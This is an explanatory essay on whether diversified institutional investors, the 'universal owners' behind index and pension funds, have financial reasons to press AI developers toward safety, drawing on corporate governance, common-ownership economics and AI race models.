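# Universal owners and AI catastrophe risk: do investors who hold the whole market have reason to prevent it?

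## Universal owners, and why one company ignores most of the damage it could cause

A universal owner is an investor so widely diversified that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Examples include large pension funds and sovereign wealth funds (pools of money that a state invests, such as Norway's). Index funds, which buy every company on a published list, hold similar portfolios. These investors own shares in the companies that build advanced AI, and also in the banks, airlines, insurers and hospital operators that would suffer if one of those AI systems caused a disaster. Some researchers and investors conclude that universal owners have a financial reason to restrain AI developers, one that the developers do not have from their own finances.

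### Externalities and limited liability

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who cause it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses facial recognition as an example. Suppose a company sells the software to a government, which uses it to suppress political speech. The people under surveillance are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere, and unless the law lets them sue, the company does not bear their loss. It does have to pay for any safeguards against misuse. Even a company that wants to build them may find them unprofitable, and Microsoft has asked governments to regulate the technology for that reason.

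Customers, courts and regulators normally make a company pay for some of the damage it causes. Askell and colleagues expect all three to do this less well for AI than for most products. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and it is unsettled who should pay when an autonomous system injures a member of the public. A developer that slows down to test may also lose the advantage of being first. Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, but use it as a worst case because the other motives of a company's staff and founders mostly favour caution.

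Even under a strict liability law, limited liability would cap shareholders' losses at the value of their shares. If a company owes its victims more than it has, it goes bankrupt, and the victims cannot claim the shareholders' houses or other investments to cover the rest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has still to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, its shareholders together could lose at most $1.5 trillion, even if a disaster cost the world $3 trillion.

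The victims would probably collect far less than that. Most of a young company's market value comes from profits investors expect in later years, which a disaster would wipe out. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the share sale and a private placement brought in another $107.3 billion. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, so its suppliers would be claimants too.

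A company that considers only its own share price therefore has no reason to distinguish between a disaster that would ruin it and one many times larger. It also has little reason to count smaller harms that no court would trace back to it.

### Diversification and the risk it leaves

Diversification means spreading money over many investments so that the failure of any one does little harm. It works well against firm-specific risk, such as a failed product or a dishonest chief executive. For example, Vanguard's fund for the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had 7.55% of its money in the chip maker Nvidia on 31 July 2026 (Vanguard, 2026). If Nvidia had become worthless and nothing else had changed, the fund would have lost 7.55%, which would have been painful but survivable. Most of its other holdings are much smaller.

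Systematic risk is risk that hits most investments at once, such as a recession or war, so investors can't remove it by holding many of them. Thakar's *The next systemic risk?*, written for the British pensions consultancy LCP, divides AI risks into three kinds. The first is an individual company's bad use of AI, which investors can reduce by diversifying. The second is market-wide risk, which calls for a different mix of assets, such as more bonds and fewer shares. The third, which the paper calls "systemic", covers events that could destabilise or even collapse the financial system, such as trading programs all selling at the same moment, AI-assisted cyberattacks, or a loss of human control over highly capable systems. The paper rates this third kind as by far the hardest to manage.

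An AI disaster would have both firm-specific and systematic effects. A diversified investor would hardly notice the collapse of the developer's own share price, but could avoid the systematic damage to other companies only by making the disaster less likely.

### Who the universal owners are

Two kinds of institution stand between a saver and a company, and the literature often conflates them. An asset owner is the institution whose money is invested, such as a pension fund, a university endowment or a sovereign wealth fund. An asset manager is the firm paid to invest that money and, usually, to vote the shares. For example, a teacher's pension contribution might go to a state pension fund, which pays BlackRock to run an index fund that holds shares in Alphabet, the owner of Google. The teacher and the pension fund bear the gains and losses, while BlackRock earns a fee.

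*Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (Quigley 2019) reserves the term "universal owner" for pension funds, endowments, sovereign wealth funds and similar institutions, and proposes "universal manager" for the large firms that invest on their behalf. Quigley separates them because she thinks the managers' incentives discourage them from dealing with climate change and other catastrophic risks, even though the two groups hold similar portfolios. An index fund is hard to classify because it holds a universal owner's portfolio, but the firm that votes its shares is a manager.

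Three American managers dominate index investing: BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, known as the Big Three. Vanguard owns a stake in nearly every listed US company (ThinkAdvisor, 2025). Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* put the three firms' combined share of the US stock market at roughly 20% in December 2025. A weaker source, the DEV Community post *$15.8 Trillion*, arrives at about 25% by adding up the holdings the firms reported to regulators for the end of 2025. Their combined stake in one large company, the ratings and index business S&P Global, falls between these estimates. For late 2025, base.report lists Vanguard with 10.19%, BlackRock with 8.49% and State Street with 4.73%, or 23.4% in total.

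*Hidden power of the Big Three?* (Fichtner, Heemskerk and Garcia-Bernardo, 2017) found that the three firms, counted as one holder, were the largest shareholder in 88% of S&P 500 companies. Their share of the votes can exceed their share of the stock because many small shareholders never vote. Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management* (2020) put their share of the votes cast at S&P 500 companies at about 25%.

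### Where the idea came from

In the early twentieth century, the typical large American company had thousands of small shareholders, each with little power over its managers. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described this separation of ownership from control in 1932, and it became the standard problem of corporate governance. By the end of the century, institutions had accumulated many of these scattered shares. According to *Universal Owners*, an undated page from Universal Asset Owners, the American corporate governance writers Robert Monks and Nell Minow argued that large institutional investors had collectively become the owners of corporate America and were responsible for how it was run.

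James Hawley and Andrew Williams turned the observation into a theory. In *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (1997), they reported that by the 1990s fiduciaries, meaning institutions that manage money on others' behalf, owned more than half of the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations. *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000) brought the term "universal owner" into the debate. In that book, they argued that a pension fund with a stake in a broad cross-section of the economy has to weigh what each company does to all the others it owns. A factory that pollutes a river may increase its own profit while reducing the profit of a fishery downstream, and the fund owns both. In *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (2011), Hawley included sovereign wealth funds such as Norway's and Australia's among universal owners, and wrote that universal owners' long-term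 interests coincide "to a large degree" with those of the economy as a whole. The two can still differ because an economy contains a good deal that no fund owns.

The idea has mainly been applied to climate change. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, used it to explain why investors with no evident moral agenda were pressing oil companies to cut emissions. Quigley extended it to catastrophic risk, meaning rare events whose losses far exceed ordinary ones, and this is the application closest to AI. The University of Cambridge now runs a Universal Ownership Initiative in which pension funds and endowments work together on risks too large for any one of them, such as climate change, biodiversity loss and antimicrobial resistance.

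### How a share becomes influence

Stewardship means investors using votes, meetings and public pressure to influence companies or policy. Each ordinary share normally carries a vote at the company's annual meeting, where shareholders elect directors and approve executive pay. Shareholders rarely vote against management, whose resolutions received average support of 95.6% in 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US Proxy-Voting Trends* (2026). The possibility of a vote against management can still influence companies, and Condon quotes Larry Fink, BlackRock's chief executive, calling it an "implicit sanction".

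According to *Mirror Voting* (Hu, Bishop and Partnoy, 2026), about a dozen professionals at the Big Three vote on behalf of millions of savers who never see a ballot. US rules in effect oblige index funds to vote, so small stewardship teams apply one house policy to tens of thousands of ballot items. Since 2022 the three firms have let some clients choose a voting policy. Institutions with about a quarter of the eligible assets have joined BlackRock's scheme, but fewer than 5% of invited individual investors have.

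Much of the work happens in private meetings between these teams and company executives, and outsiders cannot easily tell what comes of them. Shareholder proposals are more visible. An investor places a request on the company's ballot, for example that the board publish a report on some risk. In the US most such proposals are advisory, so a board may ignore one even if a majority votes for it. Average support for environmental and social proposals, which include most AI proposals, fell from 18.8% in 2023 to 11.6% in 2025, while support for governance proposals held steady at around 30%. These averages leave out proposals that investors withdraw before the vote, often because the company has conceded something. Condon counts 39 such withdrawals on climate in 2019 and treats them as the better measure of success.

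A pension fund that picks its own shares can also sell them, but an index fund must keep a company for as long as the index does. Selling is also a poor answer to an externality, because a fund that sold its Alphabet shares would lose its vote and still own the other companies that an accident at Alphabet could damage.

### Which AI developers an index fund owns

Which AI developers an index fund owns depends on the index it follows. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all build large AI models and belong to the S&P 500, so any broad US fund holds them directly. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which makes the Grok models, went public in June 2026 and joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 7 July. It started with a small weight because insiders could not yet sell most of the shares. Lee (2026), in *SpaceX set to get weighting boost in Nasdaq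 100 after index rebalance*, reported that its weight would rise from about 1.28% to 2.82% in September as more shares came onto the market. Funds with roughly $1.7 trillion follow the Nasdaq-100.

Anthropic is joining the major stock indices in stages. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and entered MSCI's global indices at the close of 30 November. FTSE Russell set 21 December for its global indices, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*, and Nasdaq chose the same date for the Nasdaq-100. The S&P 500 admits only companies with positive earnings over the latest four quarters, so analysts at Morningstar expect Anthropic to wait at least a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*. Until then, an S&P 500 fund owns Anthropic only indirectly, through Amazon and Alphabet, each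 of which holds a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price.

OpenAI remains unlisted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Garfinkle 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*), and by December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027 (Exame 2026, *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões*). Index funds hold a slice of it through listed shareholders, chiefly Microsoft and the Japanese group SoftBank. SoftBank is so closely tied to OpenAI that reports of a delayed listing hurt it in June (Dina 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*), but a fund restricted to US companies does not own SoftBank. The rest of OpenAI belongs to its non-profit foundation, its staff and private investors, and no index covers it.

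Some AI developers have no listed shareholder, so index funds own no part of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that a private hedge fund set up in 2023, was for a long time the best-known example. An accident at such a developer would still affect the companies an index fund does own, but the fund would have no vote at the developer.

### Three positions

Advocates of universal ownership argue that universal owners are already exposed to much of the harm an AI disaster would do, and so have reason to pay to prevent it. Sceptics such as Bebchuk and Hirst (2022) reply that the managers who cast the votes have weak incentives to spend money on stewardship and strong incentives to defer to company executives. Others think faster AI is in the owners' interest, because the same portfolio would receive the profits as well as the damage. The disagreement is partly about how much of a disaster's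 cost would reach a portfolio, and whether the calculation can include human extinction, after which no investment pays out. It is also about what these investors have done so far about AI and earlier dangers, and how much power they have over developers whose founders often control the vote.

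## The case that diversified owners have reason to prevent AI disasters

Economists say that a universal owner internalizes the harm its companies do to one another, meaning that it bears losses that would otherwise fall on strangers and so has reason to weigh them. Condon argues that a diversified owner should therefore want a company to stop a harmful practice whenever the owner's share of the cost of stopping is smaller than its share of the benefit to its other holdings.

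### Condon's estimate for Exxon and Chevron

Condon applies the rule to oil companies. She imagines that BlackRock forces Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40% each, and assumes both share prices fall by 20% as a result. BlackRock's funds would lose $6.3 billion, which implies their stakes in the two companies were worth about $31.5 billion.

To estimate the benefit, she used DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of how emissions warm the planet and how warming reduces economic output. She compared present trends with a scenario in which 1% of industrial emissions were removed every year until 2100, and added up the difference in damage over 100 years, discounting future damage by 7% a year. By this calculation, the cut would spare BlackRock's portfolio $9.7 billion of damage, so BlackRock would come out $3.4 billion ahead even after making two of its own holdings less valuable.

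The answer would change if the avoided damage were a little over a third smaller. On the other hand, a lower discount rate would raise the benefit, since at 7% a dollar of damage fifty years from now counts for only about three cents. The estimate also assumes that the share prices would fall 20% and that climate damage reduces a diversified portfolio's income in proportion to its effect on the economy. A later section takes up the second assumption for AI. Condon calls the estimate an oversimplification, partly because it leaves out how oil markets would respond. If Exxon pumps less, other producers may pump more, which would remove some of the benefit. The same problem arises with AI developers, who also have rivals.

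She also offers some evidence from how investors behave. If emissions cuts were good for the oil companies themselves, investors with large holdings in those companies alone should support them, yet they appear to back climate resolutions less than diversified institutions do. Index funds have also been among the investors pushing hardest for companies to disclose climate risks, although they cannot sell a company's shares in response to what it discloses. Both observations fit the idea that these institutions are protecting their whole portfolios. Other scholars have proposed another explanation that also fits, which is that index funds vote this way to attract younger savers.

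### When a safety measure is worth its cost

A similar calculation applies to an AI developer deciding whether to pay for a safety measure, such as six more months of testing before a release. Suppose the measure costs the developer c, counting lost profit as well as spending, and lowers the probability of a disaster by d. The disaster would cost all listed companies together L. An investor who owns a fraction f of every listed company pays f × c through its stake in the developer, and its expected losses fall by f × d × L. It favours the measure if

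f × c < f × d × L, or more simply, c < d × L.

A fund's ownership share scales both its costs and its benefits from a safety measure, so the share cancels out. A fund that owns 0.01% of every company and one that owns 8% would therefore favor the same measures. The larger fund has more money at stake, so it has more reason to spend staff time pressing for them.

An investor whose only holding is the developer instead compares c with d times the developer's own loss, which cannot exceed what the developer is worth.

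Some invented figures illustrate how much more a diversified owner would accept in safety costs than an investor who holds a single AI developer. Suppose the world's listed shares are worth $130 trillion and a disaster would destroy 20% of that, or $26 trillion. A safety measure cuts the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 1% to 0.9%. The diversified owner would accept a cost of up to 0.1% of $26 trillion, or $26 billion. Now suppose an investor holds only one developer, worth $3 trillion, whose shares would also fall by 20%. This investor would lose $600 billion in the disaster, so would accept a cost of at most $0.6 billion. If the disaster wiped out the developer entirely, that limit would rise to $3 billion, about a ninth of what the diversified owner would accept.

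A measure costing $5 billion falls between the two limits. A fund that owns 1% of every company would pay $50 million for it through its stake in the developer and avoid $260 million of expected losses. An investor who owns only the developer would vote against the measure, because the company would spend $5 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 billion.

Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the probability of an event that has never happened. It may be easier to calculate how much the measure would have to reduce the probability to justify its cost. If it costs $5 billion, the diversified owner needs a reduction of about 0.02 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 5,200, while the single-company investor needs more than 0.8 percentage points. Two investors with identical beliefs about AI risk could therefore disagree about the measure simply because their holdings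 differ.

The condition changes when holdings are uneven. A fund that owns twice as large a fraction of the developer as of other companies would accept a cost to the developer of only about $13 billion, because it pays a double share. A fund that owns none of the developer pays nothing and should favour any precaution. An S&P 500 fund is close to that position with OpenAI, but it has no vote there.

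The cost c also depends on what else the owner holds. Part of what a cautious developer loses goes to competitors that the diversified owner also holds, so the measure costs the owner less than it costs the developer. But a delay may deprive thousands of other companies in the owner's portfolio of a useful product. The advocates and those who think the owners gain more from faster AI disagree mainly about whether that loss outweighs the benefit of safety.

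### Why Gordon limits the argument to market-wide risk

The condition above counts only average gains and losses. Gordon (2021), in *Systematic Stewardship*, starts from portfolio theory, in which investors will also give up some return to reduce risk. Since diversification already removes most company-specific risk, Gordon concludes that large index funds should focus their stewardship on systematic risk.

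On this view, the diversified owner is willing to pay more. Suppose an investor has all of its wealth in the market and a relative risk aversion of 3, where 0 means indifference to risk. With the illustrative figures and an unlikely disaster, the most it would pay rises from $26 billion to about $37 billion, because losing a fifth of its wealth hurts it more than proportionally. Gordon points out that Condon's oil example is, strictly speaking, about higher expected returns rather than lower risk, though he thinks it illustrates the same way of looking at a portfolio.

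He is much less hopeful about attempts to improve individual companies. If Burger King is run better, it mostly takes customers from McDonald's, and an index fund holds both. His larger example is Apple, then worth $2 trillion. A campaign that raised its value by 5% would earn $5 billion on paper for a fund holding 5% of the shares, but most of that gain would be offset by losses at other large companies in the fund, such as Google and Microsoft. The fund also knows less about any one business than a specialist activist does, because it buys shares without researching them.

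Gordon names climate change and financial instability as market-wide risks that funds should try to reduce. He more tentatively adds social instability, and suggests that a fund could back managers who resist layoffs at the expense of profit. His main example is the failure of a very large bank. Suppose an activist investor wants the bank to take bigger risks to raise its returns. Someone who owned only that bank might agree, but an index fund should side with the cautious managers, because the bank's collapse would damage all the fund's other companies, as the failure of Lehman Brothers did in 2008. After that crisis, an official British review partly blamed institutional investors for failing to restrain the banks, and Britain's first Stewardship Code followed in 2010.

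An AI developer is more like a bank than an oil company. No single oil company can set off a climate shock, so a fund that presses one of them must hope that others follow. If a single AI system can cause a disaster across the economy, one developer's decision could matter as much as Lehman's did. The case for treating AI as a market-wide risk depends on how likely such a disaster is and whether it would harm listed companies in general.

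Gordon wants funds to favour disclosure of market-wide risks, support regulation and respond to other shareholders' proposals, without drawing up plans for each company. He calls this "leading from behind". The approach suits funds that compete on low fees, and he argues that their managers have some reason of their own to adopt it, since a crash shrinks the assets on which they charge fees. The next section examines whether that reason is strong enough.

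He also doubts the more ambitious claims about universal owners. A portfolio may internalize a good deal of harm, but its investors also have interests outside it, and share ownership is heavily skewed towards the rich. A fund could protect its own portfolio well and still ignore losses that fall mostly on people with no shares.

### What a shareholder may ask of a company

A company's directors have a duty to their own company, so they cannot spend $5 billion of its money simply because doing so would help airlines and insurers that have the same shareholders. Shareholders have more freedom. Condon notes that they have no legal obligation to vote for what is best for the company, and Gordon likewise says that the law constrains directors' decisions but leaves shareholders without control free to choose how they vote.

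In practice, investors tend to give directors a reason they can accept. Condon observes that investors who ask oil companies for climate measures usually argue that these protect the company itself from future regulation or damage to its reputation, and she finds these arguments weak in places. She suggests that a plausible business purpose lets institutions pursue the interests of their whole portfolio without challenge. An investor in an AI developer could do the same by arguing that safety protects the brand or avoids lawsuits. That may often be true, but it would justify only the measures that pay for themselves at the developer. In the illustrative example, that standard is $0.6 billion, far below $26 billion.

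A manager that applies a single voting policy to all its funds can also help some clients while hurting others. A measure that benefits its broad index funds may hurt a saver who has put everything into its technology fund. A pension fund that pays all its members out of one diversified pool avoids this problem.

### Profit weights

Diversified owners might also restrain AI developers by making them compete less intensely. Common ownership means that the same investors hold shares in competing companies. An investor who owns equal fractions of two rivals gains little when a customer moves from one to the other, but loses money on both holdings in a price war or a spending race.

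Economists express the idea as a profit weight, using an approach that goes back to Julio Rotemberg in 1984. A company, A, is assumed to maximise its own profit plus some fraction of the profit of its rival, B. That fraction is the weight. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021), in *Common Ownership in America*, calculate it from who owns what:

weight on B = (γ₁b₁ + γ₂b₂ + …) ÷ (γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + …)

Each number stands for one of A's shareholders. The letter a is the fraction of A that the shareholder owns, b is the fraction of B, and γ is the shareholder's influence over A's managers. A weight of 0 means the company cares only about its own profit, and a weight of 1 means it values its rival's profit as much as its own, as it would after a merger.

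Suppose an index fund owns 10% of company A and 10% of company B, a founder owns 30% of A and none of B, and everyone else's holdings are too small to matter. If influence is proportional to shares, the weight on B's profits in A's decisions is (0.1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.1. Without the founder, the weight rises to 1, although the fund still owns only a tenth of A. If the founder's shares carried extra votes, the weight would fall below 0.1. The result therefore depends heavily on whether there is a large undiversified shareholder and on how influence is assumed to work.

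The average weight that an S&P 500 company would give another's profits, if it followed its shareholders' interests exactly, rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 by 2017. Backus and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the general spread of diversified investing rather than to the growth of BlackRock and Vanguard. These weights do not show that any company behaves this way.

Profit weights can be applied to disasters as well as to prices. A developer that gave other companies' losses a weight between 0 and 1 would accept a safety cost somewhere between the single-company limit and the diversified owner's. With the same illustrative figures, and the same weight on every listed company, the limits are:

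| Weight on other companies' losses | Highest safety cost the developer would accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.6 billion |
| 0.1 | $3.1 billion |
| 0.7 | $18.4 billion |
| 1 | $26 billion |

### The airline dispute

Economists disagree about whether shared owners soften competition. The best-known evidence that they do comes from American airlines, many of which have the same large shareholders. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, *Journal of Finance*, 2018) linked overlapping ownership to higher fares, and economists have argued about the finding ever since. A 2017 article by Daniel O'Brien and Keith Waehrer on the effects of common ownership is subtitled "We Know Less Than We Think".

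Much of the argument is about how the effect could come about. A fund with a small stake in each of several airlines does not set fares, and would risk prosecution if it asked the airlines to raise them together. Executive pay is a less overt route. Condon cites several studies that find companies sharing more owners with their competitors are less likely to tie executives' pay to beating those competitors. An executive who earns nothing extra for taking a rival's customers has less reason to start a price war, even if no shareholder has said anything about prices.

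Asset managers have strong legal reasons to deny that they affect competition. Gordon advises index funds to stay out of individual companies' strategies partly because their best defence in an antitrust case is that they have no way to affect competition. Condon finds it awkward that asset managers deny this influence while advertising their power to make companies cut emissions.

Gordon also thinks that competition authorities should treat the two kinds of influence differently. Preventing a market-wide disaster helps workers and consumers as well as shareholders, whereas higher fares take money from passengers. Slower competition between AI developers might lower the chance of disaster, but it would also raise prices and delay products for customers. That makes it harder to defend than a plain safety measure, and an investor who asked competing developers to slow down together would raise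 antitrust concerns.

### Shared owners in an AI race

Less competition could also lead to more caution, since Askell and colleagues expect companies to invest less in responsible development when they are racing. In the worst case, they write, competitors could cut this investment until the winner gains almost nothing.

Two models from 2026 try to estimate how strong this pressure is. In the calibration used in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs get through the "takeoff", a period of very fast AI progress, in 18 months. They take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research effort for all three to maximise their joint payoff. An investor with equal stakes in the three labs and no other holdings would want this rule. A universal owner would also count the damage to its other companies, which the joint payoff leaves out, and might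 prefer to go slower still. But it would also count those companies' gains from having better AI sooner, which the payoff leaves out along with consumers' gains.

The exact months deserve little weight because the calibration breaks down for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months. The result for a lab that adopts the slower pace alone may be more useful. Its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. In the condition c < d × L, d is therefore smaller when one developer acts alone than when all of them adopt the measure.

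*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a harsher version, in which two players race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. Suppose one player expects the other to deploy its system soon. If it waits, it loses the prize and still faces the risk of a catastrophe from the other's system. Deploying first carries the same risk but gives it a chance at the prize. Because the risk is the same either way, making the catastrophe larger does not make either player more cautious.

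This is a serious problem for the argument that universal owners will restrain AI developers because they bear the harm. Tan's players also bear the harm, and they still race. In terms of the earlier condition, each believes that its own restraint would not lower the probability of disaster, so d is close to zero and no value of L makes caution worthwhile. This conclusion depends on the players being sure that the race will continue. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players decide before the race begins, and restraint can hold if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first.

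Tan finds that sharing the prize can remove the incentive to race. His example is a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to give away part of its profits. Common shareholders could have a similar effect, since an investor with equal stakes in both companies would collect the same amount whichever won. The investor would gain nothing from a race between them, and could ask whether either should deploy at all. This would change the outcome only if both companies acted on the investor's wishes. Tan's other remedy is liability, but in his model the penalty must be at least twice the cost of the catastrophe to each company. If the catastrophe is large enough, limited liability prevents any company from being made to pay that much.

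### Who owns several developers at once

Any broad US index fund already owns several of the competing AI companies. Once a Nasdaq-100 fund also holds Anthropic, a customer who switches from Google's Gemini to Claude will only move money from one of the fund's holdings to another.

Developers also own parts of each other. Alphabet, for example, owns about 7% of Anthropic, a competitor. Each dollar that Anthropic's shareholders lose therefore costs Alphabet about seven cents, no matter what other stocks Alphabet's shareholders own. Amazon also competes with Anthropic and owns part of it.

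These overlaps are too weak to make the companies behave like one firm. A 7% stake gives Alphabet a small interest in Anthropic's success, but Alphabet keeps all the profit from a customer it wins for Gemini. A few people have voting control at Alphabet and at Meta, and the profit-weight formula gives diversified shareholders little influence at such companies. The owners with the clearest interest in a slower race have no direct vote at OpenAI or DeepSeek.

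### Bostrom's proposal for wide ownership of AGI companies

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the host government, with shares that people and governments all over the world can buy. He offers this as an alternative to a state project modelled on the Manhattan Project or a new international body.

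Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company, "AGI Corp". Foreign governments may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Share classes with more votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. The US government could help the company stay ahead by hindering its competitors, and could waive antitrust law so that the company could buy them. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several, but he notes that, with several, a company that declines to build a harmful product may only leave the market to another.

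One of Bostrom's reasons resembles the argument about common owners. A country that holds part of the leading AGI company receives some of the profit if that company wins, so the country has slightly less reason to race against it. Bostrom claims only a marginal effect, and thinks foreign ownership is now far too low to make America's rivals give up their own projects. He can imagine a stake making the difference if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

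He also expects the shareholders of an AGI company to care about more than its profits, because its products could change their lives in ways that no dividend would make up for. This partly answers Gordon's complaint that a portfolio is a poor stand-in for the person who owns it. Condon's investor wants the oil company restrained because the investor's other shares would fall, while Bostrom's shareholders might want AGI Corp restrained because its products could harm them personally.

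Voting power would still depend on wealth. Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient of world share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, so he considers open investment less unequal, although most people would have almost no say under either arrangement.

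Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he offers it for comparison with the alternatives, without a high level of conviction. When he wrote in mid-2025, investors who wanted a direct stake in Anthropic or xAI, then the developer of Grok, had to negotiate privately. Anthropic and SpaceX have since listed, so ordinary savers can buy shares in both, and many will own them through an index fund without having chosen to.

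## The case that fund managers will not act on that reason

A saver in an index fund would gain if an AI developer took more care, but the fund manager votes the shares, meets the executives and pays the staff who do this work. The manager earns a fee and keeps only a small share of any gain. Sceptics argue that this share is too small to make managers do much about harm that one company causes to others, and that managers also have their own reasons to leave companies alone.

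### The manager's share of the gain

When their clients' portfolios rise in value, firms such as BlackRock and Vanguard gain only the extra fees they charge on the larger sum, as the law professors Kahan and Rock point out in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023).

In this report's illustrative figures, a manager's funds hold 5% of every listed company, a stake worth $6.5 trillion, and charge 0.05% of assets a year. The safety measure from the previous section, which lowers the probability of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points, is worth $26 billion to all shareholders and $1.3 billion to this manager's clients. If share prices rise to reflect the lower risk, the manager collects an extra $650,000 a year in fees. The clients also bear $250 million of the measure's $5 billion cost, which reduces the manager's gain to $525,000 a year.

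Let φ be the annual fee and s the cost of the manager's own work to get the measure adopted. As before, f is the fraction of every company held, c the cost to the developer, d the reduction in probability and L the loss to all listed companies. The clients would want the manager to do the work if

s < f × (d × L − c),

but the manager recovers its costs within a year only if

s < φ × f × (d × L − c).

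The clients' limit is $1.05 billion and the manager's is $525,000. The extra fee would recur, so the manager might count later years' fees too. Even if the fee lasted forever and the manager discounted it at 7% a year, it would be worth $7.5 million today, 1/140 of the clients' limit.

The fee shrinks the measure's cost and benefit to the manager by the same proportion, so a measure that is good for clients is still good for the manager. A manager that has to vote anyway therefore has a slight reason to vote as its clients would wish. But the fee discourages the work before a vote, such as hiring people who can judge a developer's safety tests, meeting its directors or persuading other shareholders.

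Bebchuk and Hirst (2019) conclude in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* that index fund managers have strong incentives to spend too little on stewardship and to defer too much to company executives. They also found that the Big Three devote little staff time to most of the companies they hold and have private contact with only a small minority. The firms concentrate on departures from standard governance principles and pay limited attention to other matters that could be important to their investors. A developer's testing practices would probably be one of those other matters.

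*Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (Lewellen and Lewellen, 2022) estimates that in 2017 the average institution gained an extra $129,000 in annual fees when one of its shareholdings rose by 1%. The gain was $19,600 for small companies and $307,600 for large ones. $650,000 looks respectable beside these figures, since it is roughly what a manager would earn from raising the value of two large companies by 1% each. It would also pay for two specialists if each costs $300,000 a year.

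But Lewellen and Lewellen's figures include money that flows into a fund after it performs well. A safer AI industry would lift every fund that tracks the same index, so no saver would have a reason to switch. The improvement would also be hard to see, and if share prices never reflected the lower risk, the manager's fees would not rise. Its reward would be a slightly smaller chance of losing a fifth of its $3.25 billion in annual fees.

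The usual reply is that larger managers have more reason to act, because a manager's gain grows with the fraction of the market it holds, while the cost of a meeting or a well-researched report stays about the same. Kahan and Rock, who are otherwise pessimistic, accept that the largest managers would earn a meaningful amount from reducing the harm their companies do to one another, and that these managers have much stronger incentives than a shareholder who owns only the offending company. A $2 million campaign would use up about 0.06% of the illustrative manager's fees. Bebchuk expects the Big Three to grow, and told Harvard Magazine that they could cast up to 40% of the votes at S&P 500 companies by 2040. John Bogle, who founded Vanguard, called index funds "the best hope for corporate governance". So the largest managers could afford to act, and the best of them might break even. That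 is a thin margin to rely on for preventing a $26 trillion loss, and it disappears if the campaign is unlikely to succeed.

### Free riding among funds

When one manager persuades a developer to adopt a safety measure, every shareholder in the market benefits. The illustrative manager pays the whole cost of the campaign, but its clients receive only 5% of the gain and other investors receive 95%. A competing index fund that did nothing would report the same return. Since index funds compete largely on price, a manager that spends more on stewardship than its competitors can advertise that stewardship but not a better return.

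Managers who pick shares face a milder version of the problem because, unlike index funds, they can buy more of a company before trying to improve it. Bebchuk, Cohen and Hirst (2017) conclude that both kinds of manager underspend, but that the problem is especially acute for index funds. They think activist hedge funds, which buy large stakes in a few companies and campaign for changes, have substantially better incentives. Those incentives are of little help here, because a hedge fund with a large stake in one AI developer profits when that developer's share price rises. It has no financial reason to ask for a measure that costs the company $5 billion and saves it $0.6 billion.

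The growth of index investing could therefore reduce stewardship overall, depending on which investors it replaces. In simulations in *The Economics of Investor Engagement* (Heath, Ringgenberg and Macciocchi, 2025), the total value that investors add to companies by engaging with them falls if index funds grow because active managers leave the market, rather than because they all shrink in proportion.

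American securities law makes it expensive for the Big Three to overcome free riding by sharing the work. Kahan and Rock give the example of the three firms agreeing to replace the boards of Exxon and Chevron. As a group holding more than 10% of the shares, they would probably have to hand over any profit from buying and selling those shares within six months, and index funds buy and sell constantly as savers add and withdraw money. Kahan and Rock write that in practice the three firms do not coordinate or even discuss their positions at particular companies.

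Asset owners have more room to cooperate than fund managers because they keep the gains. Suppose ten pension funds each own 0.5% of every company and each pay $300,000 for a joint team that works on AI safety. If the team gets the illustrative measure adopted, the ten funds gain $1.05 billion after subtracting their share of its cost. The $3 million would therefore be worth spending if the chance of success were more than one in 350. Other investors would still benefit without paying, but the ten funds would not need their contributions.

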